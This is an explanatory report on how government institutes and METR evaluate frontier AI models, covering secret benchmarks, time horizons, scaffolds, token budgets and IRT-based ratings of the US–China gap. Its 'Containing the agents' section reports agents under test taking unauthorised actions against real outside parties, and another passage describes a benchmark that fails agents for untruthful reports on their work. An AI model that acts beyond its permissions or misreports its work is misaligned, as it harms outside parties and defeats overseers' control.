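| Opus 4.6 | 60 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
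| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41 | 73 |

The gap between the best and worst of the five models in the July report is 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 38 points on PortBench, which is secret. The models' ranking also changes between the tests. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 17 on PortBench, much too large a difference to be due to chance.

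Opus 4.8 also scored 8 points higher than the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but the two did equally well on PortBench. Either the newer model became better at repairing Python projects but no better at translating tools, or part of its gain came from familiarity with a public test. As with GLM-5.2, the figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that the pattern isn't limited to Chinese models.

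PortBench gives partial credit. CAISI reports the maximum percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes, so Mythos Preview could in principle have scored 80.1% without translating any tool completely. A word counter that fails on a fifth of its inputs can't replace the original. Without the share of tools that passed every test, nobody outside CAISI can tell how often a model produced a usable replacement.

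### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

An 80% score on PortBench is not directly comparable to an 80% score on SWE-bench Verified. METR devised a common measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

The method has three stages. METR first has skilled people do a range of tasks, from very short to very long, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and records its successes and failures. Finally it fits a curve of the chance of success, $p$, against the human time, $t$:

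$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,\ln\frac{h}{t}.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t=h$ the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even. $\beta$ is how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, the usual statistical choice for outcomes that are either success or failure. It uses the logarithm of time, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

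Suppose a model attempts 60 tasks. Twenty of them take people 15 minutes, twenty take an hour and twenty take four hours, and the model completes 16, 10 and 4 of them. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each time the task gets four times as long, the odds fall to a quarter, so $\beta=1$ and the curve fits exactly:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{60\text{ minutes}}{t}.$$

The 50% horizon is one hour, so a model with a "one-hour time horizon" fails half of its one-hour tasks. An 80% chance of success requires odds of 4 to 1, which shortens the horizon to 15 minutes. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to leave the model alone with a job.

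Timing people is expensive, and the UK AI Security Institute uses experts' estimates of how long its tasks would take. If the experts overestimated every task by a factor of two, the horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but its growth rate wouldn't change, because the same factor would apply to old and new models. If they overestimated only the longest tasks, which they have probably seen few people do from start to finish, progress would look faster than it was.

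In the institute's software tests, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the tasks that take an expert an hour or more. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%. Their 50% horizon on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task (in expert time) that they complete half the time, rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. The institute estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months or faster. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

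These tasks had clear goals and results that software could check. They left out the work of finding out what colleagues want, which takes up much of a person's time when they join a project. A one-hour horizon on such tasks therefore probably overstates a model's ability to do an hour's worth of ordinary office work.

The method also needs tasks that models fail. METR had too few of these in spring 2026, when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

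To see why, suppose a stronger model in the invented example completes 19 of the 20 one-hour tasks and 17 of the 20 four-hour tasks. The 50% point now lies beyond the longest task, so the tester has to extend the curve to reach it. A curve through those two results reaches 50% at about 29 hours. If the model had failed one more four-hour task, the horizon would have been about 14 hours, or half as long. The tester's decision whether to count a run in which the model cheated could make the same difference.

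Longer tasks would solve the problem, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to complete them. If ten people each spend 40 hours on a task, finding out how long it takes requires 400 hours of expert time.

### Nearly finished work

Tests of longer projects usually check many separate requirements, and testers have to decide how to score a program that meets most but not all of them. Co-Design Bench, which researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities published on 26 October 2026, shows how much the results depend on that decision. The press covered the benchmark in November.

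The researchers collected 37,463 requests from 26,314 real sessions in which people used coding agents to change existing applications. They looked for signs of trouble, such as a user rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's changes by hand. According to Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), experts chose 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 acceptance criteria for them, which the agent never sees. Automatic graders checked the criteria by operating the changed application in a browser and reading its code. A second checker then reviewed the passes and partial passes to catch features that looked right but did nothing.

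GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models. On average, it met 69.9% of a task's criteria, but it met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second, averaging 66.1% of the criteria and meeting all of them in 18.3% of tasks. Grok 4.6 came last, averaging 51.1% of the criteria and meeting all of them in only 6.6% of tasks.

The two measures diverge because a single failure is enough to leave a task unfinished. A task has 8.5 criteria on average. If an agent met each one with a probability of 69.9%, and its failures were independent of one another, it would meet all of them in about

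$$0.699^{8.5}\approx 5\%$$

of tasks. Astra's 26.4% is far better than that, so its failures must cluster. It gets some requests entirely right and misunderstands others badly enough to miss several criteria at once. An agent with independent failures would have to meet about 92% of the criteria to finish even half the tasks.

Partial scores also give easy and difficult requirements the same weight. An agent can earn most of the credit by putting every button in the right place, even if one of them doesn't work. menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l'IA* gives the example of an agent that changes a figure in a table but not the total that depends on it. The agent may have failed only one criterion out of nine, but the table is useless.

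Requests that involve several connected changes are the hardest. Astra finished 41% of the smaller edits, which came with material such as a screenshot or a recording, but only 17.9% of the changes across a whole repository. All ten models scored lower on repository tasks that combined three or four types of change, such as layout and content, than on those with one or two.

The researchers deliberately picked requests that had given people trouble, and the agent had to get each one right without further input from the user, so the 26.4% is not a failure rate for programming with AI in general. In real use, a person would look at the result and ask for a correction. The software around the model, called a scaffold, also affects results. AI Founders reported that one of the smaller models met between 56% and 75% of the criteria on repository tasks, depending on its scaffold.

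Other tests from autumn 2026 show the same gap, though its size varies. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), where agents develop games, GPT-6 Astra passed between 92% and 99% of the checks in each category but fully completed only 26 of 47 tasks. The ranking also depended on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a slightly larger share of one group of checks than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks (21 compared with 24). In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), agents worked from companies' product plans in existing repositories. Most scores fell between 52 and 78, but the best agent delivered everything in the plan only 14% of the time.

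Agents do much better in *Zero2Repo* (2026), which asks them to build a repository from scratch. Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 15 of the 17 tasks. It passed 99.6% of the tests on one of the remaining two and 96.3% on the other, which no system completed. Starting from scratch may be easier in one respect, because the agent has no existing code to understand or break.

An agent's own early code can become an obstacle later, however. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents a series of steps, each building on the code from the steps before, and counts a task as solved only if every step earns full credit. Nine leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, had four attempts at each of 69 tasks. For 38 of the tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt. The models did worst when they had to build a system and then change its behaviour release by release,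 and none succeeded in more than 8.8% of its attempts at these tasks. The target is clearer when the task is to make a program faster at every step without breaking it, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts at such tasks.

Employers also expect more than working code. The 60 tasks in *sudo L7* (2026) imitate the work of a staff engineer, a senior programmer whom colleagues trust to make decisions alone. Most of the tasks come from three companies' private code. An agent whose code works can still fail 55 of the tasks for poor judgement, and 48 for not reporting truthfully on its work. The best models passed 31% to 34% of the tasks.

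Whether a government should care more about partial or complete scores depends on who would use the model. A capable programmer can repair a program that is 90% right, so partial scores are a reasonable guide to how much the model would help that person. For an agent that works without supervision, the share of tasks it finishes is the better measure. Reports should give both, and CAISI could do so for PortBench without revealing any of its tests.

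Cyber tests are programming tests in which the agent has to find and exploit faults in software. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model able to complete a task that typically requires more than ten years' experience. In CAISI's July results on attacking a web browser's code, Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The British institute also uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, so a small gain in reliability per step can raise the rate of complete attacks much more than the average number of steps completed. If an agent had a 95% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would complete the attack in about 19% of attempts ($0.95^{32}$) and average about 15 steps.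 At 98% per step, it would complete the attack in about 52% of attempts and average about 23 steps.

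## How a test is run and why the set-up changes the score

An agent that repairs a program or attacks a simulated network needs instructions, tools and a limit on how long it can work. The tester chooses all of these, and the same model can score tens of points higher with one set of choices than with another. Testers use the term "elicitation" for trying to get a model's best performance, which includes writing better prompts, supplying better tools, and allowing more time and more attempts.

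### A run from start to finish

The tester first needs access to the model. CAISI uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, but it had to install GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro itself from their trained parameters (the weights). It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because the developer, Z.ai, seems to give its own users that version.

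A company may also give an institute access to an unreleased model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Results from such tests apply to the version tested, which may differ from the one customers eventually get.

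The tester then writes the prompt, picks a scaffold and a budget, and sets the reasoning level, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. In its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model at the "max" reasoning level and used GPT-5.5 results at "xhigh". For models it installs itself, CAISI follows the developer's recommended settings.

CAISI then checks the set-up by reproducing a score the developer has published, as it did with GPQA Diamond for both Chinese models. Without this check, it might mistake the effect of a mistyped setting, or damage from the compression, for a weakness in the model. But the check covers only short questions, and could miss a fault that appears when an agent uses tools over hundreds of steps.

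Finally, the software runs the items, records everything the model wrote and did, and marks the results. Testers need to read at least some of these records. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes UK AISI's practice, notes that two models with the same pass rate may have behaved quite differently, and that agent tests depend on so much software that bugs are likely.

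### Inspect

UK AISI runs its tests with Inspect, software that it built and in 2024 released for anyone to use. According to AISI's *Inspect* page, an evaluation has three main parts. The dataset holds the items and their answers, so the pH question would be one row with 4.76 beside it. The solver is the series of steps that produces a response. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply, while others ask the model to criticise its own answer or turn the model into an agent with tools. The scorer marks the result.

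Keeping these parts separate makes comparisons easier, because a tester can swap one company's model for another's by changing a few words in a command and leave the items, solver and scorer unchanged. Testers can also use Inspect to give human experts the same computing tasks, which helps establish a human baseline, and to run companies' own agent products, such as Claude Code.

CAISI also uses Inspect. For most agent tasks, including PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, it uses Inspect's built-in "ReAct" agent, in which the model repeatedly reasons about what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. For ExploitBench, the test of attacks on a web browser's code, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and adjusted the ReAct agent to resemble the agent in the public version.

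Using the same plain scaffold for every model is fair in that none gets special treatment, but some models may score further below their best than others. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks this is probably due to differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget.

### What a token budget counts

A limit on tokens has to allow for the way agents work. A model usually has no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole conversation again each time. Most of what an agent reads is therefore repetition, which costs much less to process than new text. CAISI deals with this by weighting the tokens:

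$$\text{weighted tokens}=O+0.23\,U+0.02\,T,$$

where $O$ is the number of output tokens, $U$ the number of unique input tokens and $T$ the total number of input tokens, repeats included. A new input token counts in both $U$ and $T$, so it uses 0.25 of a token the first time and 0.02 each time the scaffold sends it again.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls while fixing a bug. It writes 100,000 tokens, and its conversation grows to 200,000 tokens of input. If the average call contains 100,000 input tokens, the total input is 10 million, and

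$$100{,}000+0.23\times 200{,}000+0.02\times 10{,}000{,}000=346{,}000.$$

That is within CAISI's limits of 500,000 for a SWE-bench Verified problem and 1 million for PortBench. But the agent's next call would use about 4,000 weighted tokens just to reread the conversation.

The weights roughly follow companies' prices, but no single formula can match them all. At the prices CAISI listed in May, with the discount for repeated text, this run would cost about $0.84 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.34 with GPT-5.4 mini. The same budget in weighted tokens can therefore cost different amounts with different models.

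UK AISI usually reports unweighted totals, in which the same run would count as 10.1 million tokens. Comparing the two institutes' budgets without converting them makes CAISI's look far smaller than they are.

### Prompts and scaffolds

The prompt from Z.ai was a few lines long, but it added 5 to 10% to mathematics scores in CAISI's July assessment. CAISI did not say whether every model received it, so the comparison may have been unfair. The July mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the same as those CAISI published on 1 May, about six weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. They may come from runs without the prompt, in which case GLM-5.2 had help that the other two models did not.

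Scaffolds can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games, in which an agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It is a test of general reasoning, but it offers an unusually clear comparison of two scaffolds with one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Scaffold | What the model keeps between moves | GPT-6 Astra's score | Cost of the run |
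|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter so that the agent can continue when it would otherwise run out of room. The higher-scoring set-up also cost less, probably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the same rules again. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with the reasoning level set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 percentage points more than at maximum reasoning with the Standard scaffold.

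OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. But when Astra came out in September, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. On that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

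Astra's 62.7% is the score to use when ranking models, because the Standard scaffold is the same for every company. Security officials usually want to know what people could do with Astra, and the 99.9% is the better measure of that because a serious user would turn on the features that help.

A test result can also become outdated. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute listed new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods among the reasons to retest a model, even one that had not changed.

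### Larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, measured how models perform when testers let them do much more work than usual. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All six used the same Inspect scaffold, with compaction for long conversations. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

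The first column of figures gives the upper end of the budgets that published tests typically use, and the gain is the average across models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
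| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are also easy to misread. They are small mainly because testers already give programming agents large budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within the small budget normally used for that test.

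Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from having more guesses. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it wasn't. The 25.2-point gain is relevant to hackers, who can check an answer by running the code, but the 9.3-point gain is a better guide for novice chemists, who usually can't check a protocol. Even 9.3 points is an overestimate, because the scoring counts correct answers that the model later abandoned.

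The token budget greatly affects results on cyber tasks. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Testing is expensive because it involves running many tasks several times each.

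Success rates in those tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so the model gains a little over 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens. At some point a larger budget mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

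Token budgets also affect time horizons. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person, and tasks that take people an hour require millions of tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones.

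A failure at a small budget may thus mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to establish how large a budget must be before extra tokens stop helping models complete new tasks. METR (2026) similarly holds that a plain score is enough where more spending hardly changes it, but that elsewhere the measure has to account for spending. Results at low budgets are still useful because they show what someone with little money could do.

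### Safeguards off, then on

CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. These are filters that a company runs around a model, and a blocked answer would look like a lack of ability. CAISI did not remove the model-level safeguards, which are the model's trained tendency to refuse, so some refusals may still have lowered the scores.

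Safeguard tests measure what an ordinary user can get from a model, so CAISI ran the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On ten ExploitBench tasks, it counted how many messages an agent completed before the safeguards stopped it, up to 300. GLM-5.2 never refused in these tasks, although it refused most of a separate set of openly malicious cyber requests. Its safeguards seem to respond more to the wording of a request than to the work involved.

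CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without additional filters, even in the safeguard tests, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way. Those users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The safeguard tests measured only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts, so a determined person could achieve at least as much as the results show.

### Containing the agents

A thorough capability test gives an agent tools, a large budget and reduced safeguards, which also make it more dangerous if it escapes the test environment. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, about half of which affected an outside party, according to a security company's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents.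 What about the victims?* UK AISI also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and on 1 October it described changes to its security.

Containment can also change the score. Inspect runs a model's code in a sandbox, but the UK AI Security Institute built its own sandbox tools because existing ones had drawbacks. Some, for example, ran code securely but denied the agent internet or file access. An agent that can't look anything up is safer to test, but it may fail a task it could do in ordinary use.

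On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance defines control incidents and aims to help these organisations prevent, prepare for and respond to them. It is particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and government institutes often test such agents. ExecutiveGov reported that the guidance draws partly on CAISSI's experience of testing leading models securely. The TechRadar writer objects that it addresses the organisations running the agents and offers little to those whose systems the agents enter.

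## How scores are combined into one measure of ability

Testing produces a separate score for each benchmark, but governments usually want to know which model is better and by how much. CAISI therefore combines each model's scores into one rating. In May 2026 it used these ratings to claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. That claim depends on how precise the individual scores are and how CAISI combines them.

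### The error in a single score

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. In CAISI's July results GLM-5.2 got 91.4% of them right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90.4%, or 181 questions against 179. The standard error of GLM-5.2's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.914\times 0.086}{198}}\approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 percentage points, and DeepSeek's is 2.1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 87.5% to 95.3% for GLM-5.2 and from 86.3% to 94.5% for DeepSeek. The standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2.0^2+2.1^2}\approx 2.9$ points, nearly three times the difference itself. These scores give no reason to think that either model knows more science.

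That calculation treats the models as if they had sat different exams. Since they answered the same questions, a tester can do better by comparing them question by question, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is then

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. For leading models it is typically between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), because they tend to find the same questions hard. At 0.5, the error in this comparison falls from 2.9 points to about 2.

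Suppose both models got the same 172 questions right and the same 10 wrong. GLM-5.2 alone was then right on 9 questions and DeepSeek alone on 7. Only those 16 questions help show which model is better, and 16 coin tosses often split 9–7. It is harder to tell whether chance explains GPT-5.5's five-point lead over DeepSeek. That lead is about twice the ordinary standard error but 2.7 times the paired one, if the correlation is again 0.5. CAISI's July table gives a standard error for each model but no paired comparisons.

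The right measure of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that the set might have included. A tester can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as it likes by repeatedly running the same 198 questions. Repetition averages out random variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions, so generalized accuracy stays uncertain. Security officials mostly care about generalized accuracy, because someone planning an attack would ask a model questions outside the set.

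For that purpose, CAISI's errors on the small contest sets look too low. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 ± 0.8% on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME. CAISI does not explain the calculation, but it seems to have given the model each problem seven times and treated the results as answers to 210 separate problems. The score matches 207 right answers out of 210, for which the usual formula gives an error of 0.8 points, and a single attempt at each problem could not produce it. Miller warns against this method because answers to the same problem are not independent. If GLM-5.2's three wrong answers all came from one problem, the error would be about 1.4 points.

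GPT-5.5's result on that set, 100.0 ± 0.0%, is a case where the formula breaks down altogether. Suppose a model always solves 95% of such problems and always fails the rest. It would still have about a one in five chance ($0.95^{30}$) of getting a set of 30 that it can solve completely, and testers would then report no uncertainty at all. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* argues that on small benchmarks the usual method tends to understate uncertainty dramatically. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

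### Ability and difficulty on one scale

CAISI combines benchmark scores using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational and psychological testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A plain average would make a poor rating because adding a hard benchmark would lower every model's average, and models from different years have rarely been tested on all the same benchmarks.

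CAISI chose the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, for its simplicity and because it predicts results well. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. METR's time horizons use the same kind of curve, but METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it, while CAISI infers it from which models succeed. For the May evaluation, CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

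The method can rank models that did not take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap. In a hypothetical case, an old model solves half of a set of equally easy tasks, and a new model solves 10 out of every 11 of them. The new model also solves half of a harder set that the old model has not attempted. The new model's odds of success are 10 to 1 on the easy tasks and 1 to 1 on the harder ones, a tenfold drop. The old model's odds should drop by the same factor, from 1 to 1 on the easy tasks to 1 to 10 on the harder ones, which means it would solve about 9% of the harder set.

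CAISI reports ability in points and calls the result an "IRT-estimated Elo", after the rating system used in chess. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

$$\text{difference in points}=400\,\log_{10}(\text{odds ratio}).$$

Only differences matter on this scale. Adding 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 0 does not mean a model can do nothing.

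In May, GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1260, Opus 4.6 had 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 and GPT-5.4 mini had 749. The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is 460 points, which gives an odds ratio of

$$10^{460/400}\approx 14.$$

If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

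Both models' ratings have 95% intervals of ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, which means odds 11 to 18 times as high. DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is too small to be sure of, because the mini model's interval is ±46 points.

The factor of 14 applies to one task at a time, and differences in total scores are much smaller. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were between 1 and about 5 times DeepSeek's on the tests in the May table, excluding OTIS-AIME, on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. A wide spread of difficulty among the tasks in each benchmark could explain this. Suppose DeepSeek solves 95% of the tasks in one half of a benchmark and 5% in the other, for a total of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.6% and 42%, for a total of 71%, which is only 2.5 times DeepSeek's overall odds. CAISI's reports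 don't give the difficulty of individual tasks, so outsiders can't check whether this accounts for the whole discrepancy. It may instead be that a single scale fits these models badly.

### From points to months

To turn the ratings into a lag, CAISI first had to weight the tests. In May it gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine benchmarks CAISI listed. It may therefore have counted for as much as a fifth of the total, and each of the three mathematics contests for about a fifteenth. If each benchmark's weight is spread evenly over its tasks, one OTIS-AIME problem counts more than ten times as much as one bug in SWE-bench Verified.

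Equal weights are a choice, although they are easy to defend as neutral. A department that worried mainly about hacking would have good reason to count cyber tests for more than a fifth of the total score.

CAISI then plotted the ratings against release dates and drew a straight line through each country's leading models. CAISI counts a model as leading if it rated higher than every earlier model from the same country. In the July version, the lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

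The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart. If the American line is $R(t)=a+bt$, with $b$ in points per month, a Chinese model with rating $R_C$ and release date $t_C$ lags by

$$L=t_C-\frac{R_C-a}{b}.$$

The comparison uses the date when the line for American models reached the Chinese model's rating. For DeepSeek V4, that date was about eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

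CAISI did not publish the slope of the line, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5.5 was on the American line when DeepSeek V4 came out, American models gained 460 points in eight months, or about 58 points a month. At that rate, an error of 40 points in the gap would change the lag by only about three weeks, so sampling error is a minor weakness of the eight-month figure.

Converting the gap into months makes the lag depend on how fast American models improve. If they had improved twice as quickly, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of four months. Chinese models could even fall further behind in ability while the lag in months got shorter.

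### How well the eight months hold up

DeepSeek's own technical report implies a much smaller lag. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

In CAISI's results, the two models are close in mathematics and fairly close in science. GPT-5.5 has large leads on three other tests: 79% to 46% on ARC-AGI-2, 78% to 44% on PortBench, and 71% to 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. Outsiders can't rerun the first two in full, because PortBench is secret and the makers of ARC-AGI-2 have shown the set of tasks CAISI used to only a few organisations. Keeping test questions secret guards against contamination, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the tester's results.

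CAISI describes the hacking set as public, so others can check that result. However, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only a subset and used the IRT model to estimate (or "impute") its score on the full set. This is sensible, because a model that solves several hard challenges will probably solve most of the easier ones. But the estimate will be wrong if DeepSeek is unusually good or bad at the kinds of challenge that CAISI skipped. Most of the gap in that domain therefore has less evidence behind it than appears from the two figures in the table.

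Tests that are nearly saturated hardly affect the comparison. In a one-parameter model, the information that a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.03 when it is 97%, so a typical contest problem tells CAISI only about a ninth as much about these models as a task of the right difficulty would. Mathematics nominally has a fifth of the weight but does little to separate the leaders. Harder mathematics tests might have widened the gap or narrowed it. NAAIMES advises anyone testing the most advanced models to look for saturation before choosing a benchmark.

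The IRT model also assumes that every task draws on one general ability. An AI model with uneven skills therefore gets a middling rating that describes none of them well. DeepSeek V4, for example, is nearly level with the leaders at contest mathematics but far behind at hacking. More elaborate versions of IRT let some tasks separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, or allow for guessing, which matters on a four-option test like GPQA. Those versions need more data to fit reliably, and they still would not make a single number of months a meaningful summary of uneven skills.

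CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, which is its answer to the suspicion that it picked unflattering tests. DeepSeek's report gives no comparable assurance. But CAISI's commitment does not make its suite neutral, because an agency can choose in advance to give a lot of weight to abilities that matter to it, and CAISI's mandate makes cyber one of them.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also questions the trend. It points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the index of model ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows a roughly constant gap. It adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Part of the disagreement may come from the scales, because Artificial Analysis averages test scores and CAISI's scale is based on odds. A model at 70% has 2.3 times the odds of one at 50%, while a model at 95% has 6.3 times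 the odds of one at 75%. Both gaps are 20 points, so the gap would look constant on a percentage scale but widen on CAISI's.

CAISI's own later work also gives a shorter lag. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Yet GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 score within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which the July report lists both. GLM-5.2 may have come out closer to the frontier because the set of tests changed. The July list leaves out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and no longer includes an abstract-reasoning domain.

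The British institute's estimate is lower still. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute estimated in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models, including both of these, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. There is good evidence that Chinese open models were some months behind in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that the gap was eight months or that it was growing. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing American export controls as one of the causes.

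### A rating from one benchmark

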